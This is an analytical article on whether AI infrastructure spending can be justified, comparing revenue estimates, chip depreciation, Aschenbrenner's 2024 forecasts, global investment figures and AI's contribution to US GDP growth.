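Only money from final customers counts toward the requirement. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI application, whose maker pays Anthropic $60 for the use of its model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for computing. The three companies together report $200 of revenue, but only $100 came from the final customer. For the same reason, the revenue Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon get from renting computers to OpenAI and Anthropic can't be added to those two companies' own sales.

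The investor Tyler Newton removed some of this double counting in July 2026. The table gives Newton's estimates from *Follow the Money* (2026) in billions of dollars a year.

| | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2026) | 47 |
| OpenAI (February 2026) | 25 |
| Google's Gemini | about 15 |
| Other model developers | 4–8 |
| AI applications | 50–70 |
| Less applications' payments to model developers | −25 |
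| Total | 116–140 |

Only the Anthropic and OpenAI figures come from the companies, and both are probably out of date. By July, Cahn was citing a rumor that Anthropic had reached $60 billion. The estimate for applications includes companies such as Palantir and Databricks, which also sell things other than AI, but Newton doesn't list Microsoft's Copilot assistants separately, so the total could be too high or too low.

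Revenue has grown much faster than the requirement in percentage terms. In June 2024, OpenAI had revenue of $3.4 billion a year, which was most of the industry's revenue but only 0.6% of the $600 billion that Cahn calculated was needed. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $72 billion, about 5% of the $1.5 trillion then needed. In dollars, though, the requirement rose by $900 billion, while the two companies' revenue rose by about $70 billion.

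Newton also estimates that the owners of the data centers receive about $55 billion a year. He assumes that model developers spend 60% of their $91 billion in revenue on computing, and he adds a small amount that applications spend directly. He counts $2.1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2024 through 2026, so the annual return is 2.6%. Equipment that lasts seven to ten years would need to bring in 10–14% of its cost a year just to cover depreciation, and he considers even those lifespans generous.

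Newton's 2.6% is too low as a measure of the whole investment. He divides by all the capex planned for 2026, which includes spending on things other than AI and a lot of equipment that is not running yet. His numerator also excludes revenue from the computers that companies use themselves, and Meta uses nearly all of its computers itself.

### The margin, hidden gains and railroads

Cahn's second doubling is the easier of the two to dispute. If companies keep a margin *m* on AI, each dollar of cost requires 1/(1 − *m*) dollars of revenue, or $2 at a 50% margin. According to Newton, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported gross margins of 33–44%, at which each dollar of cost requires $1.50 to $1.80 of revenue. That would reduce the $1.72 trillion to about $1.3–1.5 trillion.

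But a customer's dollar usually passes through two companies that each want a profit. If the cloud company kept 30% of its revenue and the AI company 40%, the multiplier would be 1/(0.7 × 0.6), or about 2.4, and the requirement would be about $2 trillion. In 2023, Cahn's 50% margin was for the company selling to the final customer, and he noted that cloud companies would need more on top. In 2026, his 50% covers both. A reasonable range of margins moves the result up or down by a few hundred billion dollars, too little to change the overall picture.

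A larger omission is the revenue that AI generates through products not sold as AI. When a better model helps Meta show people more relevant advertisements, Meta records the extra money as advertising revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) estimates that by mid-2025 generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter in this way to the revenue of 20 large cloud and internet companies, on top of their services' existing growth.

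That is $200 billion a year, more than Newton's total a year later. The two estimates overlap, because Synergy includes cloud services that AI companies buy, so adding them would count some money twice. Synergy's number also depends on a guess about how fast search, advertising and cloud services would have grown without generative AI, which no company publishes. Even if only half of the $50 billion is due to AI, Cahn's comparison leaves out a large source of income. That omission matters most for Meta and Google, which can use AI to improve their existing advertising businesses.

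Other critics told Cahn that building data centers is like building railroads, where the track comes first and the traffic follows. He agreed that AI would create a great deal of value, but expected investors to get less of it than the comparison suggests. The owner of the only line between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high fares, but an hour of computing on one company's GPUs is much the same as an hour on another's, and new suppliers kept entering the market. When many sellers have high fixed costs, as airlines do, competition tends to push prices down toward the cost of running the equipment. Railroad investors themselves often lost their money, and chips, unlike track, lose value as better ones arrive.

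Cahn expected this to happen sooner than it has. In June 2024, he thought the GPU shortage was over and that stockpiles would eventually reduce demand. Nearly two years later, Lee and Greenbaum described extreme shortages of computing power at AI companies and high rents even for old chips. Cahn's argument about competition may still prove right once supply catches up. In the summer of 2026, the newsletter that ran Fernholz's article also summarized a TechCrunch piece on falling GPU prices.

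### How long the chips last

A data center building can stay in use for decades, but nobody knows how long an AI chip will be worth running. Companies have to estimate a chip's useful life to calculate depreciation, so their estimate affects the profits they report. How long the chips actually remain worth running determines how much time the companies have to earn back their cost.

How long a server will remain useful is not obvious, and companies that buy similar equipment disagree about it. Microsoft in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023 lengthened the estimated useful life of their servers from four years to six. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

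Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused large technology companies in November 2025 of inflating their profits by depreciating AI equipment too slowly. He argued that the equipment does not last five or six years when Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about every year. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

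The main reply is that a chip can keep earning money after better ones appear. The newest chips train the largest models, and older ones move to less demanding work, such as answering simple requests. Lee and Greenbaum found that rents for two older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, were still high enough in 2026 to suggest useful lives of at least five or six years. The A100 came out in 2020, so it has already outlasted a three-year life. But Lee and Greenbaum add that the high rents might only reflect the current shortage. If so, a glut would lower the value of old chips just when their owners had the most trouble finding customers.

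If a company buys $60 billion of servers, depreciation reduces its profit by $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three. The cash paid and the total depreciation are the same either way. If the company chooses six years and the servers turn out to be worthless after three, it has overstated its profit by $30 billion and has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once. A company that buys more servers every year can keep reporting higher profits for longer, because the six-year schedule postpones more depreciation on new servers than it adds from old ones.

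The annual revenue needed to meet Cahn's requirement depends on how long the chips actually earn money, regardless of the lifespan assumed in the accounts. Spread evenly, $1.5 trillion is $250 billion a year over six years or $500 billion a year over three. Newton estimates all current AI revenue at $116–140 billion, and some of that must pay for data centers built in earlier years.

Cahn's $3 trillion requirement works out to $500 billion a year over six years, and the $2.5 trillion that Nvidia's actual sales imply works out to a little over $400 billion. AI revenue would therefore have to be roughly three to four times Newton's estimate, less whatever the companies gain in advertising and search. That growth is plausible within a few years, since businesses' spending on access to AI models more than tripled in 2025, according to Menlo Ventures figures that Newton cites. But if the four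 companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, Cahn's second method would add $2 trillion to the requirement, or $333 billion a year for six years.

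## Aschenbrenner's forecast and comparisons with the wider economy

In June 2024, before most of this spending had happened, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a forecast of it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He put world investment in AI at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He thought it could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

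Aschenbrenner based his estimate of AI investment in 2024 on Nvidia's data center revenue, which was about to reach $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. After allowing for other chipmakers and the rest of a data center's cost, he estimated $100–200 billion. He also expected AI to raise the big technology companies' capital spending by $50–100 billion that year. Capital spending at the four companies rose by $96 billion. He assumed that AI investment would roughly double every year after that.

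He expected the largest training cluster, a group of chips linked together to train one model, to grow faster. The computing used to train the largest models had been growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or tenfold every two years. GPT-4's cluster had the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips in 2022. At that rate, the largest cluster would have the equivalent of 100,000 in 2024, 1 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030, when it would cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of US electricity production.

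If the largest cluster grows 3.2-fold a year while total investment doubles, the cluster takes a rising share of the total. In Aschenbrenner's tables, its cost rises from a few percent of a year's investment in 2024 to at least an eighth in 2030. He thought this could happen if the industry consolidated around a few labs. One forecast can fail without the other, for instance if companies spread their money over many medium-sized sites.

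### Measuring world AI investment

The four companies' guidance of $720–740 billion for 2026 isn't directly comparable to Aschenbrenner's $500 billion forecast. It includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds, private companies such as xAI, and all Chinese companies.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both problems. Its economists started with analysts' forecast of $794 billion for US hyperscalers and subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They added other listed companies, private companies and companies abroad, and removed finance leases where they could, because another company may already have counted the same hardware. They estimated about $1 trillion in AI investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.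 The usual hyperscaler total therefore understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates American AI investment by about the same amount. By November, Goldman had raised the world figure to $1.1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

The economists Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the four companies' 2022 capital spending at about $150 billion. Subtracting that from the companies' 2026 spending in the same way leaves $570–590 billion for AI, a little over half of Goldman's world total. This is probably somewhat too high, since it assumes that their other spending has not grown since 2022.

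TrendForce, a market research firm, publishes a simpler measure, the total capital spending of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its October forecast for 2026 was $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The five American companies accounted for nearly 90% of the total in August, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). As a measure of AI spending, the total wrongly includes other spending and leaves out the neoclouds, but these errors partly cancel.

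TrendForce's earlier forecasts show how hard 2026 spending was to predict. Less than three months before the year began, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for the same companies, excluding ByteDance. By May, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the nine-company total to $830 billion. Although TrendForce is a specialist firm and had fresh data, its forecast fell short by nearly as large a factor as Aschenbrenner's straight-line projection from 2024.

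### How the forecast has held up

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | $1.1 trillion, by Goldman's November estimate | Exceeded, about twofold |
| Largest cluster in 2026: about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt | Epoch AI's trend for the largest data center passes 1 million in mid-2026; OpenAI's Abilene site was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts late in the year | Roughly on schedule |
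| Nvidia revenue above $200 billion in 2025 | About $216 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 | Met |
| One big technology company with AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | No company known to have reached it; Anthropic was at $47 billion in May | Missed |

Goldman's total is slightly too high for a direct comparison with Aschenbrenner's investment forecast because it includes Korean companies with a stake in AI, presumably memory makers, whose factories he treated separately. But the four companies' AI spending alone exceeds $500 billion.

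Aschenbrenner's growth rate for the largest cluster, a factor of 3.2 a year, has been almost exactly right so far. It equals a doubling every seven months, which is what Epoch AI has measured for the largest data center since August 2024. At that pace, the 100,000 H100s that xAI switched on in Memphis in mid-2024 would be followed by a cluster of 1 million about 23 months later. These figures describe the size of data centers, though, and the owner of a million-chip site may use much of it to serve customers and never train one model on all of it.

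Aschenbrenner disagreed with Wall Street most openly about Nvidia. By his account, analysts then expected the company's 2025 revenue to be $120–130 billion, which he thought was absurdly low.

The revenue forecast had the weakest basis. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024, and Aschenbrenner assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months. He called this a very naive extrapolation. His forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026 was also slightly too high for that growth rate, since three doublings from $10 billion give $80 billion. Anthropic came closest to the forecast, but he had in mind a company like Google, Microsoft or Meta. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, passed $100 billion in annual revenue, but Azure also sells ordinary computing. Newton's estimate for the whole industry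 in July 2026 was $116–140 billion, so all the sellers together had only just passed the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast for one company.

A June 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's essay found that investment was on track, but that the largest cluster and AI revenue were behind his forecast. The largest known training jobs then used 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, compared with about 300,000 on the forecast trend. The audit attributed the gap to networking, cooling and power rather than a chip shortage. Microsoft had reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year in January 2025, which met the first milestone, but growth was too slow to meet the next. The audit compared the four companies' total capital spending, which includes non-AI spending, with a forecast of AI investment alone. Its conclusion that investment was on track still holds after adjusting for this difference. Subtracting the companies'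 2022 spending from the $416 billion they actually spent leaves $266 billion, before adding Oracle, the neoclouds and China, compared with a forecast of about $300 billion.

Two scorecards followed in 2026. For the March one, a person wrote the prompts, Anthropic's model Claude did the analysis using web searches and the essay, and Google's Gemini criticized the results. It rated revenue the clearest miss; the most generous figure for any company was $60 billion. The second, from mid-year, also relied heavily on Claude and concluded that investment had run ahead of the forecast. The underlying figures deserve more weight than the grades, because both scorecards mostly sort press reports and Anthropic is one of the companies whose revenue is in question. By those figures, the largest cluster is now about on schedule, whereas the 2025 audit found it behind, and revenue is still short of the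 forecast.

### Forecasts for 2027

Published forecasts for 2027 range from about $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, mainly because they cover different companies. Goldman's strategists expect AI infrastructure spending by the five American hyperscalers to rise 54%, more than Wall Street expects, according to the Chinese news service 新浪财经 (2026). Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Source and date | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
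|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, all capex | 755 | 1,090 |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | The same five, AI infrastructure | 800 | 1,200 |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | The same five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, all capex | 957 | over 1,500 |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | World AI investment | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | World AI investment | 500 | possibly over 1,000 |

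If Goldman's $1.8 trillion forecast is right, the world will nearly reach Aschenbrenner's 2028 figure a year early. Goldman's strategists also estimate that the five companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. That looks low, because their spending for 2026 and 2027 comes to $2 trillion, or $333 billion a year when spread over six years, before electricity, staff or any profit. Buildings last longer than six years, but they are the smaller part of the spending.

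Each dollar of capital spending also buys less computing capacity than it did. In *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026), TrendForce estimated that memory chips would take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total rose by 50%. If the 2026 total is 100, the estimate implies that memory spending will rise from 47 to 102 and all other spending will fall from 53 to 48. It is hard to believe that the companies will spend less on processors, buildings and power combined during the largest expansion in their history. But even a smaller rise in memory's share could make spending grow much faster than computing capacity.

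### AI investment and US growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports. When Microsoft buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, so US GDP doesn't change. When the company pays a Texas builder $1 billion for the building that houses them, GDP rises by nearly the full amount.

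Estimates of AI's share of the economy differ partly because they count different spending. Goldman puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of GDP in 2026. Wachter and Wachter get 2.4% by dividing the five companies' worldwide capital spending by US GDP, and they warn that the ratio is approximate. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) gets 3.5% by adding all American investment in data centers, computers and software. Software accounts for about three-quarters of that, and much of it has nothing to do with AI.

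Spending that makes up a small share of GDP can still account for a large share of GDP growth. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. The five companies' capital spending was 0.8% of GDP in 2024 and grew 69% in 2025, so it added about half a percentage point to GDP growth before correcting for imports. In an economy growing 2% a year, that is about a quarter of all growth. If the companies then held spending at its record level, its share of GDP would barely change, but it would no longer add to growth.

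The most widely quoted estimate for 2025 came from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama. He calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. GDP excluding this investment grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. His categories cover all computers and software, whether or not they are for AI, and he did not subtract imports. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced some growth elsewhere, so the 0.1% is not a prediction of what would have happened without it.

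Apricitas estimates that AI investment, net of imports, accounted for 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% growth in the third quarter of 2025 (both at annual rates), or about 7% of it. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited by Wachter and Wachter, estimated that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year to the fourth quarter.

These estimates cover different periods, so they can't be averaged. The figure net of imports is the right measure of how much AI investment added to production inside the United States, and it shows that the boom accounted for only part of American growth. Much of the rest of the money raised output abroad. Taiwan's GDP grew 12.4% in little more than a year from late 2024.

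### Railroads, electricity and telecoms

Goldman finds that investment in earlier technologies of this importance peaked at 2–5% of GDP. It expects AI investment to reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, so the boom would be large but within the historical range. That benchmark is uncertain, however. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the late-1990s telecom boom peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, a level AI investment has already passed on every measure above.

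Railroad investment was larger relative to the economy than AI investment is. Aschenbrenner cites private British railway investment totaling about 40% of GDP from 1841 to 1850, or about 4% a year. Goldman estimates worldwide AI investment from 2023 through 2026 at $1.8 trillion, which is less than 6% of one year's US GDP.

People who built earlier networks often lost money on assets that stayed in use. British railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845. In the depression that began in 1893, companies owning about a quarter of American track went into receivership, yet US track grew from 164,000 miles in 1890 to 254,000 in 1916. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and wiped out its shareholders, but its power plants kept running. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 after laying vast amounts of fiber-optic cable, and later internet companies used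 cable that others had paid for.

AI chips won't keep their value as track and cable did, and Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. Someone who bought a failed data center in 2031 would get a useful building and a power connection, but mostly obsolete chips. The chips' short life would also help the companies that survive, because a glut would clear in a few years, while unused fiber depressed telecom prices for much longer. Oracle and the neoclouds most resemble the old railroad companies, since they borrow heavily to build one kind of asset. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have other profits to absorb a loss, which would fall mainly on their shareholders.

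### What the investment implies about expected productivity

Most economists who study AI and growth start from the tasks that AI can do. Daron Acemoglu used that approach in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, instead start from the companies' spending and ask how much more productive the companies must expect AI to be to justify it.

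In the model, a company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If productivity doubles, every piece of equipment earns more, and the company keeps buying until it has twice as much. The desired stock of equipment therefore rises in proportion to productivity, so an observer can infer the productivity gain from the rise in the stock.

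The calculation takes a few steps. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, which Wachter and Wachter treat as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, that implies a starting stock of $620 billion. Suppose productivity rises by a factor *m*. From 2024 through 2027 the companies must replace a quarter of the old stock once, expand the stock to *m* times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years. Together this costs:

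620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*) = 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75)

Actual and forecast spending for the four years totals $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives *m* ≈ 2.7. The return that investors require cancels out because it affects the desired stock equally before and after the gain. For individual companies, *m* ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

This gain applies only to the AI sector, which starts at about 3% of the economy in the model. That gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, several times Acemoglu's estimate. The paper's larger figures, 20 and 58 points, require one or two further gains of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give each further gain, one in 2029 and one in 2030, a 50% chance because those odds represent the greatest uncertainty, not because the investment data imply them.

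The data also cannot show that even the first gain is real. They indicate what managers believe, assuming that managers are not, on the whole, destroying value. Telecom executives in 1999 also invested as if demand would justify it, and the same calculation applied to their spending would have implied a large gain. Competition can also inflate the result. If five companies each build for a market that only two can win, their combined spending exceeds what any consistent set of expectations would support. Wachter and Wachter discuss both possibilities and write that, if the gain does not appear, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They also note that cautious managers may be investing too little, in which case 2.7 is an underestimate.

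The number is also sensitive to its inputs. About 44% of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If equipment lasts six years instead of four, the same formula gives 2.3. Wachter and Wachter also use dollars spent to measure the quantity of equipment, and consider inflation too small to matter. That is reasonable for prices in general but not for memory chips. If a fifth of the spending in 2026 and 2027 only pays for higher prices, the factor again falls to about 2.3. Even then, the companies would be counting on AI equipment to become more than twice as productive.
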